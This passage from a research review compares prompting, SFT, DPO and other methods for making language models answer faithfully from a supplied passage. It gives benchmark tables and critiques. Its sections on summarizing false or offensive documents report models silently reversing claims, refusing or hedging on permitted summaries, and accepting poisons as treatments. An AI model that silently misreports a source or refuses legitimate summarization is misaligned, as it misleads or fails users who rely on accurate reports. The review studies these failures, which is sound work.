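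| Model | Plain prompt | Speaker prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

The prompt beat SFT on three of the four models but made Llama 3 slightly worse. DPO did best on all four, and it barely changed their accuracy on a separate test of common misconceptions.

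Bi and colleagues conclude that models trained with SFT fail to generalize the aim of following the passage. Oddly, though, training on the same kind of question as ConFiQA's changed every score by less than two points. The training may have been too light.

### The speaker prompt on newer models

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) supports that suspicion. It retested the speaker prompt on newer models alongside several trained methods, including its own, ProbeRAG. ProbeRAG splits the passage into single statements and drops the irrelevant ones. A small classifier then uses the model's internal states to find statements that conflict with what the model remembers, and fine-tuning trains the model to pay more attention to them.

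*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) introduces CANOE, another trained method. CANOE uses reinforcement learning on artificial questions, some with passages that contradict common sense. The scores below are the percentage of responses that exactly match the passage's answer. In FaithEval, a different benchmark, the conflict lies in a chain of reasoning rather than a swapped name.

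| Model and method | QA | MR | MC | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, speaker prompt | 67.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 76.7 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CANOE | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 64.2 | 55.1 | 50.2 | 23.8 |
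| Qwen3-8B, speaker prompt | 69.2 | 59.5 | 61.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 63.9 | 55.0 | 50.1 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, CANOE | 86.5 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProbeRAG | 94.3 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 61.6 |

The speaker prompt still helps on ConFiQA, especially when every fact is false, but the best trained methods score much higher. On FaithEval the prompt's score drops sharply. Some of this drop could be due to format, because a model asked for Bob's opinion may answer in a full sentence, which exact match would mark wrong. Full-sentence answers would also be a problem for a developer whose software expects short ones.

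One ProbeRAG ablation removes the classifier, so no statements are marked for extra attention, which seems to leave little more than ordinary SFT on a filtered passage. Llama 3.1 8B still scored 86.4 on the QA set in this form, 19 points above the speaker prompt. The filtering probably accounts for part of that lead, but SFT on this kind of question looks far more useful than it did for Bi and colleagues.

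The trained methods had an advantage because they learned from one part of ConFiQA and were tested on another, with passages altered in the same way. On FaithEval, CANOE beat Llama's plain prompt by only three points. The DPO row for Qwen3 may also be unreliable, since every score is within 0.3 points of the plain prompt. Either the method does nothing for that model or something went wrong in the training run.

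### Telling the model which source wins

Larger models may not need the Bob prompt. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 questions about famous and obscure subjects, each with a document that gave a wrong answer. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer 95% to 99% of the time and never gave the true one.

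In the ConFiQA paper, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer to only 12.1% of the QA questions. The two tests used different questions and documents, and ConFiQA's scoring is strict. A reply such as "The passage says Mombasa, but the capital is Nairobi" fails because it includes the remembered answer, though many users would find it the most helpful reply. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that a large model can follow a false passage when told to, but often won't when the prompt doesn't say whether to follow it.

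Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, wrote false news passages for 1,827 questions about events that happened before the models' training data ended, then compared two prompts. One let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. The other told it to check whether the passage was trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer in 42.7% of cases with the first prompt and 74.8% with the second. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 33.9% to 87.0%.

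The check also lowered accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. In one case, o4-mini accepted an invented "Freedom First Caucus" from a false passage, then declined to answer when a true passage gave the real name, the America First Caucus.

The prompt had combined a request to check with a rule that the passage comes first, and the rule seems to have done the damage. On 902 questions about later events, giving the passage priority without a check raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%, and adding the check brought it down only to 95.6%. (The models knew very few of these answers, so memory offered little resistance.)

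A prompt that warned of misleading passages and prioritized the model's own knowledge had the opposite effect. On the earlier events, GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers with false ones under the checking prompt. The warning prompt restored 546 of those correct answers, with almost no loss of accuracy on true passages.

Lai and Huang count a false answer taken from the passage as a failure, while ConFiQA counts it as a success. A hospital whose guidelines changed last month needs a model that follows the passage, but a search engine that retrieves unreliable text needs one that doesn't repeat the passage's false claims. A prompt can select either behaviour for each request, whereas training a model on ConFiQA makes following the passage the default.

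A model's written reasoning gives little indication of whether its answer will follow the document or its memory. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. The reasoning was almost as similar in these pairs (0.78) as in pairs with matching answers (0.82), while unrelated pairs scored 0.14. When a document called Tsutomu Seki a politician, Claude's reasoning under both prompts described him as an astronomer who had co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. Claude then accepted "politician" under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

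### What GenDiE adds to fine-tuning

The trained methods above used training passages that contradict the model's memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, 2025) tested whether a model can learn to follow such passages without seeing any in training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with genuine passages and paragraph-long answers, then tested it on ConFiQA.

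Their method, GenDiE, adds a contrast to the SFT loss and applies it to one sentence at a time. Each target sentence $a$ has a less faithful rival $a'$ that could appear at the same point in the answer. Training maximizes

$$\sum_{a}\left[\log P_\theta(a) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P_\theta(a)\,(1-P_\theta(a'))}{P_\theta(a')\,(1-P_\theta(a))}\right)\right]$$

Here $P_\theta(a)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in sentence $a$, given the question, the passages and the preceding sentences. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5. The first term is ordinary SFT. The second trains the model to prefer $a$ to $a'$, much as DPO does, but without a fixed copy of the starting model. If $P_\theta(a)$ and $P_\theta(a')$ are both 0.5, the logarithm in the second term is −0.69. If $P_\theta(a')$ falls to 0.3, the logarithm rises to −0.36.

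The first round of training pairs target sentences from the reference answers with sentences the model wrote from memory, without the passages. In later rounds, the model writes several candidates for each sentence and ranks them by its own probabilities to make new pairs. It can rank candidates the same way when it answers a question, drafting up to nine for the next sentence and keeping the best three.

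The table shows three scores for ConFiQA and two for ASQA. AlignScore and the entailment score, which comes from a T5 model, both estimate whether the passages support the answer. The other columns give the percentage of responses that contain the passage's answer and the average percentage of reference answers found.

| System | ConFiQA AlignScore | ConFiQA entailment | ConFiQA answer present | ASQA AlignScore | ASQA answers found |
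|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 44.6 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 75.1 | 47.2 |
| Llama, prompted | 50.7 | 30.8 | 55.1 | 76.9 | 40.3 |
| Llama, SFT, greedy | 44.9 | 40.7 | 34.6 | 65.3 | 41.9 |
| Llama, SFT, beam search | 66.0 | 62.9 | 59.7 | 73.9 | 44.6 |
| Llama, SFT plus contrast, greedy | 64.7 | 59.9 | 65.3 | 71.7 | 42.9 |
| GenDiE, greedy | 72.3 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 73.9 | 43.6 |
| GenDiE, sentence search | 80.7 | 80.7 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 45.8 |

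SFT's large lead over prompting comes from comparing fine-tuned Llama, using beam search, with GPT-4o, a different model. The prompted Llama is a fairer baseline. It gave the passage's answer in 55.1% of responses, against 34.6% for SFT with greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at every step. SFT scored higher than the prompted Llama only with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and chooses among them at the end. Li and colleagues give no beam-search result for the prompted Llama, so it's unclear how much of SFT's lead is due to training.

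The prompt was also far from the best available. It told the models to use only the supplied search results, but its two solved examples came from ASQA, where the passages are genuine. In Zhou and colleagues' test, such examples raised GPT-3.5's memorization ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%. Using two examples with altered facts, or attributing the passages to Bob, might have closed much of the gap.

The clearest evidence for training is that adding the contrast to plain SFT raised the share of responses with the passage's answer from 34.6% to 65.3%. Both versions used the same reference answers and greedy decoding, and no training passage was false. Plain SFT never shows the model an answer from memory or teaches it to avoid one.

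Working sentence by sentence helps mainly with long answers. A version of GenDiE that ranked whole answers did slightly better at giving the passage's answer on ConFiQA (77.9%), where a name is enough to answer, but its AlignScore on ASQA was nine points lower. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, that version gave the right date, then added that the phone was "a game-changer in the mobile phone industry", which wasn't in the passages. The sentence-level version kept to the release date and the announcement.

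On ASQA, what the model remembers usually matches the passages, and prompting works well. GPT-4o found more of the reference answers than any other system, and the prompted Llama had a higher AlignScore than either version of SFT.

### Training on one true and one false passage

A retrieval system may also return passages that contradict each other. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the false one. Each of their 1,653 examples contains a real extract from a document, a fictitious extract on the same subject, a question, and an answer that GPT-4o wrote from the real extract alone. In the Kenya example, one passage would name Nairobi and the other Mombasa, and the target answer would be "Nairobi". The prompt includes a file name for each passage and an instruction to use only the information provided.

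Training took 20 steps of 64 examples each. GPT-4o then judged whether each test response kept to the real extract. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, or from about 38 errors to 3 in 165 questions. Ratings for helpfulness and depth were also high after training. Marking off the passages with XML tags made no clear difference, and final accuracy with them was 97.0%.

What the model learned is unclear. Nothing in the prompt states which passage is true, and the model has no memory of an obscure contract or company report to compare the passages with. But the real extracts came from documents written by people and GPT-4o wrote the fictitious ones, so the model may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style or the invented file names. That would explain why so little training was enough. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic text may differ from real retrieval errors. If a search returned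 last year's report along with this year's, both written by the same accountants, the model would have no such clue.

The baseline was also a weak test of prompting. An untrained model that answered from the fictitious passage was following its instructions, since that passage was part of the information provided. Lee and colleagues didn't try a prompt warning that one passage might be false. Their training examples always contain exactly one true passage and one fictitious one, so the results don't show how the model would behave with two true passages or two fictitious ones.

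### An early side-by-side test

*THaMES* (Liang, Arun and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few early attempts to compare prompting, retrieval and LoRA within one system. It generated questions from academic papers, political news and Wikipedia, paired each question with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and tested whether models could tell the two apart. It didn't test how models handle passages that contradict what they remember.

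The prompting method was chain-of-verification, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them separately and revises. "Retrieval" here meant looking up similar questions that the model had previously got wrong and adding them to the prompt, which is closer to few-shot prompting than to supplying a source. These are the accuracies at spotting hallucinated answers:

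| Model | Original | Verification prompt | Past failures in prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 60.0% | 62.4% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | – |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.6% | 45.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-4o-mini improved most with past failures, while Llama did best with the verification prompt. Liang and colleagues had the resources to test LoRA only on Llama. They report that it improved detection because the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.613 to 0.664. But recall was 100% and precision 49.7% on a test split evenly between the two kinds of answer, so the fine-tuned model must have given the same verdict almost every time.

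When Llama wrote its own answers, LoRA raised their correctness from 0.479 to 0.567 but cut their faithfulness from 0.397 to 0.234. The other Llama results appear to come from a compressed version of the model, so compression may explain part of these differences. Still, the training set consisted of correct answers to questions the model had failed, which may have taught it facts rather than how to use a source.

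## Summarizing claims the model rejects

Some false claims are harmless, such as that Mombasa is Kenya's capital. Others are claims that developers train models not to spread, such as that vaccines cause autism or that one ethnic group is lazier than another. Content moderators, historians and lawyers still need accurate summaries of documents that make such claims. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues asked 22 models to summarize false and offensive documents (*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, 2026). The models often refused, weakened the claim or reported its opposite. An instruction to report only what the document states nearly removed the problem in some models and made it worse in others.

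### The paired documents

Zahraei and colleagues built 940 pairs of documents. Each document is about 264 words long and reads like the announcement of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair share a template and differ only in the study's conclusion, which appears in three places. In one pair, for example, one document concludes that babies should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. Because the rest of the text is the same, a consistent difference between summaries of the two documents should come from the conclusion.

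| Group | Pairs | Agreeing conclusion | Opposing conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 386 | mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA | COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA |
| Facts and mathematics | 248 | The Earth orbits the Sun | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| Contested questions | 306 | The multiverse is untestable speculation | The multiverse is a scientific hypothesis with support from cosmology |

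Of the 386 safety pairs, 104 concern false claims about health or science and 282 concern prejudice. A conclusion is labeled "agreeing" if a model's training should lead the model to accept it. Zahraei and colleagues assigned these labels themselves, regardless of how an individual model would have answered. This is reasonable for claims about the Earth's orbit but rather arbitrary for claims about the multiverse.

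The conclusions in a pair aren't always exact opposites. One agreeing document concludes that people of all religions vary widely in their behaviour, while its partner calls Muslims criminal and dangerous. The second conclusion is offensive as well as false, so a model may handle it differently because it avoids repeating slurs.

The main measure is the gap between a model's faithfulness rates on the two kinds of document:

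$$\text{gap} = F_{\text{agreeing}} - F_{\text{opposing}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 99.0% of the agreeing documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the opposing ones. This gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest of any model under a plain prompt. In 311 of the 940 pairs, only its summary of the agreeing document was faithful, and the reverse was true in 7.

Every model had a gap of at least 3.8 points. The gap averaged 30.7 points for safety documents, 16.8 for facts and mathematics, and about zero for contested questions. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a gap appears only when a model has a confident belief about the claim. But their contested group includes a claim that people have exaggerated the Armenian genocide for political purposes, which most models would probably reject if asked. The institutional style and the arbitrary labels may partly explain the near-zero result.

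### Hedging, correcting, refusing and reversing

A second language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, sorted each response into one of eight kinds. The examples below are made-up summaries of a document in which a study confirms that the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Behaviour | Example | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | The study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | The study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
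| Hedging | The study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | The study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Correction | The study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Reframing | This satirical text imagines a study in which the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
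| Silent reversal | The study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

Silent reversal is the most harmful because the reader has no reason to suspect it. One document concluded that children of same-sex parents suffer psychological damage, but GPT-4o summarized it as finding "no evidence" of such harm. A moderator who read only the summary would approve the document. Most published text about claims of this kind probably reports that studies found no evidence, which would make the model likely to produce those words even when the document in the prompt says otherwise.

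Models with similar faithfulness rates can fail in very different ways. These are the results for opposing safety documents with a plain prompt:

| Model | Faithful | Refused | Silently reversed | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 47% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 1% | 15% | 24% |
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 36% | 0% | 47% | 17% |

The 70B model in Tulu-3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, was faithful at a similar rate to Claude, but it reversed nearly half of the claims, while Claude mostly declined to summarize them. About two-thirds of Claude's failures across all 940 opposing documents were on documents about prejudice. Claude was faithful on 87.5% of false claims about health and science, compared with 64.4% for GPT-4o. Claude also added a visible correction to 23% of the documents with false facts or mathematics. Its readers would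 usually know that something was missing or that the model disagreed, although Zahraei and colleagues describe the general problem as silent.

The scoring is also strict. It counts a correction as unfaithful if it begins with "However" but not if the same correction appears in a separate note. The judge's instructions list phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, although summaries normally attribute claims to their sources. The speaker prompt that Zhou and colleagues used to make models follow a passage works by attributing the passage to someone. The reported rates therefore overstate how often a summary would mislead a reader.

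### Reasoning before the summary

The chain-of-thought prompt told each model to think step by step about what the document claimed, then summarize it. This widened the gap in 17 of the 22 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points because faithfulness on opposing documents fell from 69.6% to 54.3%, while faithfulness on agreeing ones hardly changed.

Zahraei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought as most harmful in larger models with more preference training. The Tulu-3 models don't fit that description. The gap grew in all three checkpoints (saved versions of a model) trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, and shrank in all four that had also been through direct preference optimization, with or without later training stages.

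The gap also hides a change in the type of failure. Silent reversals became much less common in these three models, including the two whose gaps grew:

| Model | Gap, plain → chain-of-thought | Silent reversals on opposing safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1 → 40.7 | 27.5% → 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 → 21.1 | 14.5% → 6.2% |
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 31.2 → 26.1 | 46.9% → 22.3% |

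With chain-of-thought, Llama hedged 30% of the opposing safety claims and added corrections to another 17%. It became much less faithful, as measured by the gap. A reader who mainly worries about being misled without warning might still prefer these summaries.

The gap can also miss a drop in faithfulness on both kinds of document, as Claude's result shows. Its faithfulness on opposing documents fell from 66.7% to 10.3%, but the gap stayed at 32 points because faithfulness on agreeing documents fell to 42.4%. The judge found that in 65% of the reasoning on opposing documents, Claude argued that the source was untrustworthy and gave this as a reason not to report its claim. Claude often described the documents as fabricated.

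The documents were fabricated from templates that announce major findings without giving any data. A careful reader might notice this whether or not the conclusion is true, which would explain why Claude also distanced itself from so many documents that agreed with its views. Claude still summarized poorly, since nobody had asked it to assess the source, but the result may reflect its reaction to fake research announcements more than its reaction to false claims.

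GPT-4o's reasoning would be less useful to someone checking for altered claims. In its most common type of failure, the reasoning covered the document's structure or style but not the fact that the summary would change the conclusion.

### An instruction to report only the source

Zahraei and colleagues then tried a prompt warning the models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own. Earlier warnings in long documents mainly made models decline to answer more often, whereas this one was meant to make them repeat a claim that was plainly in the text.

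Across 15 models, the median gain in faithfulness on opposing documents was 8.8 points. Four models got worse and one did not change, although Zahraei and colleagues count all five as worse. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

| Model | All opposing documents | Documents about prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% → 96.1% | 58.9% → 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% → 97.0% | 68.1% → 98.6% |
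| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6% → 86.8% | 53.9% → 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% → 75.5% | 25.2% → 39.7% |
| Tulu-3 8B, final version | 73.2% → 68.0% | 50.0% → 38.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7% → 80.1% | 86.9% → 60.6% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 20.5 points to 3.6, though the model still silently reversed a few claims. For example, when a document concluded that any dose of nuclear radiation causes immediate death, GPT-4o reported evidence "refuting" the claim. The one-paragraph instruction fixed most of the problem for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so Zahraei and colleagues' conclusion that prompting is insufficient depends heavily on the model. Claude improved from 64.3% to 91.3% on mathematics but remained unfaithful on most documents about prejudice.

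Gemma-3 12B, a small open model from Google, got worse when the new instruction banned the model's own judgments. With the plain prompt, it often reported an offensive claim accurately and added a separate note disagreeing with it, which counts as faithful. With the new instruction, the notes disappeared.

Removing a note should not make a summary unfaithful, because the accurate report above it would remain. But faithfulness on documents about prejudice fell by 26 points, so Gemma must also have changed how it reported the claims themselves. This change may have replaced the notes as a way to avoid endorsing the claims. The notes can't explain the whole drop, since Gemma had added only about 60 of them across all the opposing documents. They also can't explain why Tulu-3 8B got worse, since that model never added notes.

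In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a similar instruction helped when the source text contained milder errors. They planted false details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts, such as calling Confucius a US philosopher, and checked whether summaries restored the true ones. GPT-4o restored the true detail for about 5% of the planted errors, roughly twice the rate of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Telling models to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

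The 5% rate is low partly because summaries leave out many details. GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of the errors in the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may attend more to the beginning, or that Wikipedia articles put their most important facts there. A summary is also more likely to mention those facts, whether or not it changes them.

### Extracting the conclusion instead

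Zahraei and colleagues used three other task formats to check that the problem wasn't limited to summaries. One of them, a useful reformulation, asks the model to extract the study's main conclusion exactly as the document states it.

The gap was smaller with this request than with plain summarization in 18 of the 21 models with results for both. It fell from 31.2 points to 2.5 for the DPO-trained Tulu-3 70B, and from 26.1 to 2.5 for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o's gap fell to 9.0, which was higher than with the source-only instruction. Claude's rose to 45.4, the largest gap in the study.

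The improvement makes sense because copying leaves less room for a model to change a claim. Copying is easier with these documents than with most real ones, because each has a single conclusion, which the template repeats in three places. Longer texts with several disputed claims would need a further step to combine the extracts, and a model could soften or reverse the claims in that step.

Two formats that limited the answer more tightly did not help as much. In one, the model stated the study's conclusion in one sentence, and in the other it chose whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. On safety documents, the average gap across the 19 open models was 30.6 points for the one-sentence answers and 33.0 for the multiple-choice judgments. Both prompts already included an instruction to rely only on the document.

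### What each training stage adds

Developers usually train a chat model with SFT first, then with DPO or another preference optimization method. Some models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 from each stage, so Zahraei and colleagues could compare the stages using the same documents and the plain prompt.

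| Model | Gap after SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled the gap in all four models, and the last training stage changed little. In Tulu-3 70B, silent reversals on opposing safety documents rose from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after DPO, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. DPO therefore replaced many faithful summaries with errors that a reader couldn't see.

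The small gaps after SFT show that a model can make few of these errors after SFT and many more later. They don't show that SFT fixes the problem, because these models learned from general instruction data rather than faithful summaries of disputed documents, and there is no gap from before SFT to compare them with.

Larger models tended to have larger gaps, which Zahraei and colleagues present as a general rule. In Llama-3.1, for instance, the gap was 7.2 points at 8B and 26.1 at 70B. In Tulu-3, however, the gap was smaller in the larger model after SFT and became larger than the smaller model's only after DPO. In that family, at least, size seems to matter mainly because of how it interacts with preference training.

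Zahraei and colleagues tested whether safety data was responsible by training two sets of models from Llama 3.1 8B with the Tulu-3 recipe, one on the full data and one without examples of refusals, warnings and similar behaviour. After DPO, the gap on safety documents was 40.4 points with the full data and 32.9 without the safety examples. Removing those examples also lowered the models' average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4.

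Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these topics. But more than four-fifths of the gap remained after they removed the examples, so most of it must have another cause. On facts and mathematics, the gap grew from 20.8 to 25.0 points.

They suggest that preference data often marks faithful summaries of objectionable sources as the worse response. Their evidence is mixed. They tested Tulu-3's reward model, which learns from preference data to predict which response people would favour. It scored the faithful response above the unfaithful one in 97% of pairs about contested questions and 79% of pairs about safety claims, but in only 50% of pairs about false health claims, which is chance level, and 23% of pairs about simple false facts.

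When responses came from fixed templates, the reward model usually favoured faithfulness even on safety topics, though less strongly. With real model outputs, it showed no significant preference either way on safety documents.

### Rebuilding the preference data

DPO can also reduce the gap. Zahraei and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tulu-3 8B and ran a new DPO stage on 1,119 pairs of summaries of opposing documents. In each pair, the better output $y^+$ was a faithful summary and the worse output $y^-$ was an unfaithful one. The gap after this training was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the published DPO model.

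This test used preference optimization, not SFT. The main prompting comparison covered 15 models, but not the published DPO version of Tulu-3 8B. The detailed results include that version's scores with the source-only instruction, so a comparison on one model is possible. All scores below come from tests without a system prompt (the general instruction that precedes a user's request).

| Version of Tulu-3 8B | Agreeing | Opposing | Gap |
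|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT, plain prompt | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 |
| After published DPO, plain prompt | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 |
| After published DPO, source-only instruction | 96.4% | 75.9% | 20.5 |
| After DPO on the rebuilt pairs, plain prompt | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 |

For this model, new preference data worked far better than the instruction, which reduced the gap by only about one point. But the same kind of instruction was very effective for GPT-4o.

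Most of the gain came on safety documents. Faithfulness on the opposing safety documents was 55.2% after the published DPO and 85.0% after the new DPO. Faithfulness on false facts and mathematics stayed at roughly 82%.

The retrained model still had a larger gap than the SFT model it started from, but the rebuilt pairs seem to have avoided much of the damage from the usual DPO stage. The small number of pairs may partly explain this, because a short training run changes a model less. Zahraei and colleagues don't report a run on 1,119 ordinary preference pairs, which would show how much difference the rebuilding made.

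They also didn't measure whether the retraining made the model worse in other ways. DPO normally makes a model more helpful and less willing to assist with harmful requests, and the retrained model may have lost some of those gains. A developer would need to check this before using the model in a chatbot, though the loss might matter less if the model only writes summaries.

Zahraei and colleagues also tried altering a model's internal activity without changing its prompt or weights. They compared Gemma-3 27B's internal activity as it read the agreeing and opposing versions of 82 documents, and found that most of the difference lay along one direction. Shifting the activity along a similar direction as the model wrote raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. In a smaller test, the effect collapsed at about twice the best strength. The method also requires access to a model's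 internals, which users of GPT-4o and Claude don't have.

### Real posts about health

All 940 pairs use the same artificial style, which presents every conclusion with as much authority as possible. Because few people read documents like that, Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words each.

| Model | Unfaithful, plain prompt | Unfaithful, chain-of-thought |
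|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 43.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 37.2% | 26.8% |

Chain-of-thought lowered the rate in every model, although it had widened the gap for most models on the artificial documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B improved least. Llama's refusals rose from 11% to 36%, which nearly offset a large drop in hedging. Silent reversal almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses.

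Hedging was the most common failure with the plain prompt. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that informal posts sound less certain than research announcements, so models soften the claims instead of reversing them. The rubric may also be a poor fit for these posts. If someone on Reddit writes that a herb cured their diabetes, "the author claims that a herb cured their diabetes" is a good summary, but the judge may mark it as hedging.

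The posts have no matching versions that agree with the models' training, so nobody knows how often the models would hedge when summarizing accurate health advice. The rates include any hedging that would have happened anyway, so they are more likely to overstate than understate how often models alter claims because those claims conflict with training. Zahraei and colleagues, however, treat the rates as a lower bound.

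The judge seems to have applied the rubric consistently. On 100 responses, its labels of faithful or unfaithful always matched the majority of five human annotators. However, all 100 came from a single model. And because the annotators used the same rubric, their agreement can't show whether "the author claims" should count as an error.

### When a reader wants the model to intervene

Zahraei and colleagues limit their argument to requests to report what a source says. They accept that a model should intervene when someone asks what to do, as in "Should I drink bleach?" But people can also ask for a summary to help them decide what to do. A new parent who asks for a summary of an article recommending that babies sleep on their stomachs may be about to follow its advice.

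Models don't always intervene when they should. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about whether a treatment works better than an alternative, each with reports of clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object or a poison. The altered reports might describe good results from mustard gas, a SIM card or a toxic dose of cocaine.

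None of the nine models refused to answer, and they mostly gave the conclusion that the altered evidence supported. Without the trial reports, they answered "uncertain" more often, so they could sometimes recognize an absurd treatment. A prompt encouraging scepticism helped only a little. With that prompt, every model chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. The one medical model in the main comparison, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, was no more sensitive to the changes than the general models.

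These results look like the reverse of Zahraei and colleagues' findings, but the tasks differ. Mo and colleagues kept the detailed text of real trials, and their prompts asked the model to weigh the evidence rather than summarize a bare announcement. They also tested mostly different models. A model that refuses to summarize a racist claim may still accept a poison as a treatment when the surrounding text looks like ordinary medical research.

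For a mixed request like the parent's, Gemma-3 12B's original behaviour was close to ideal. The parent needs to know what the article recommends and that the recommendation is dangerous, and a faithful summary with a separate warning provides both. A source-only instruction could ask the model to put any doubts in a note below the summary instead of banning them. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test that wording.

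## Finding causes and effects in a text

Instructing GPT-4o to report only what the source says nearly solved the problem of altered claims. Prompting has worked less well on two tasks about causes and effects: copying the cause of an event word for word from a company's annual report, and deciding whether a text presents one event as the cause of another. Fine-tuned models scored much higher than prompted ones on both. On the copying task, however, prompted models had often found the right cause but lost marks for how they wrote it.

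### Copying answers from annual reports

Researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid run FinCausal, a competition in which systems answer questions about company reports in English and Spanish. Each question comes with a short passage and asks for a cause or an effect, and the answer must be an exact stretch of the passage. The organizers care only about the causes the text gives, whether or not they are the true ones, so the competition tests faithfulness to a source.

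*Addressing Hallucination in Causal Q&A* (Niess, Razouk and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's entry for the 2025 competition. One passage reads, "Group trading continues to be subdued in large part due to legacy issues." The correct answer to a question about the main reason is "legacy issues".

Niess and colleagues developed their prompt by testing it on a small set of questions and adding rules over several rounds. The final version instructs the model to read the passage, work out whether the question asks for a cause or an effect, and copy the answer without paraphrasing. It repeats in several ways that the model should output nothing else, and it bans introductions, explanations, added quotation marks and full stops, and the bullet points that appear in some reports. If each rule responds to a mistake some model made, most of those mistakes were about presentation.

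Niess and colleagues also put 5, 10 or 20 solved examples in the prompt for Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2. Llama kept improving with more examples, but some of the other models did not. The models still added "extra explanations or several alternative answers", which the researchers count as hallucinations.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with LoRA, keeping the same prompt. The competition supplied about 2,000 training examples in each language. The table gives the percentage of exact matches with the reference answer, and similarity in meaning on a scale of 0 to 100.

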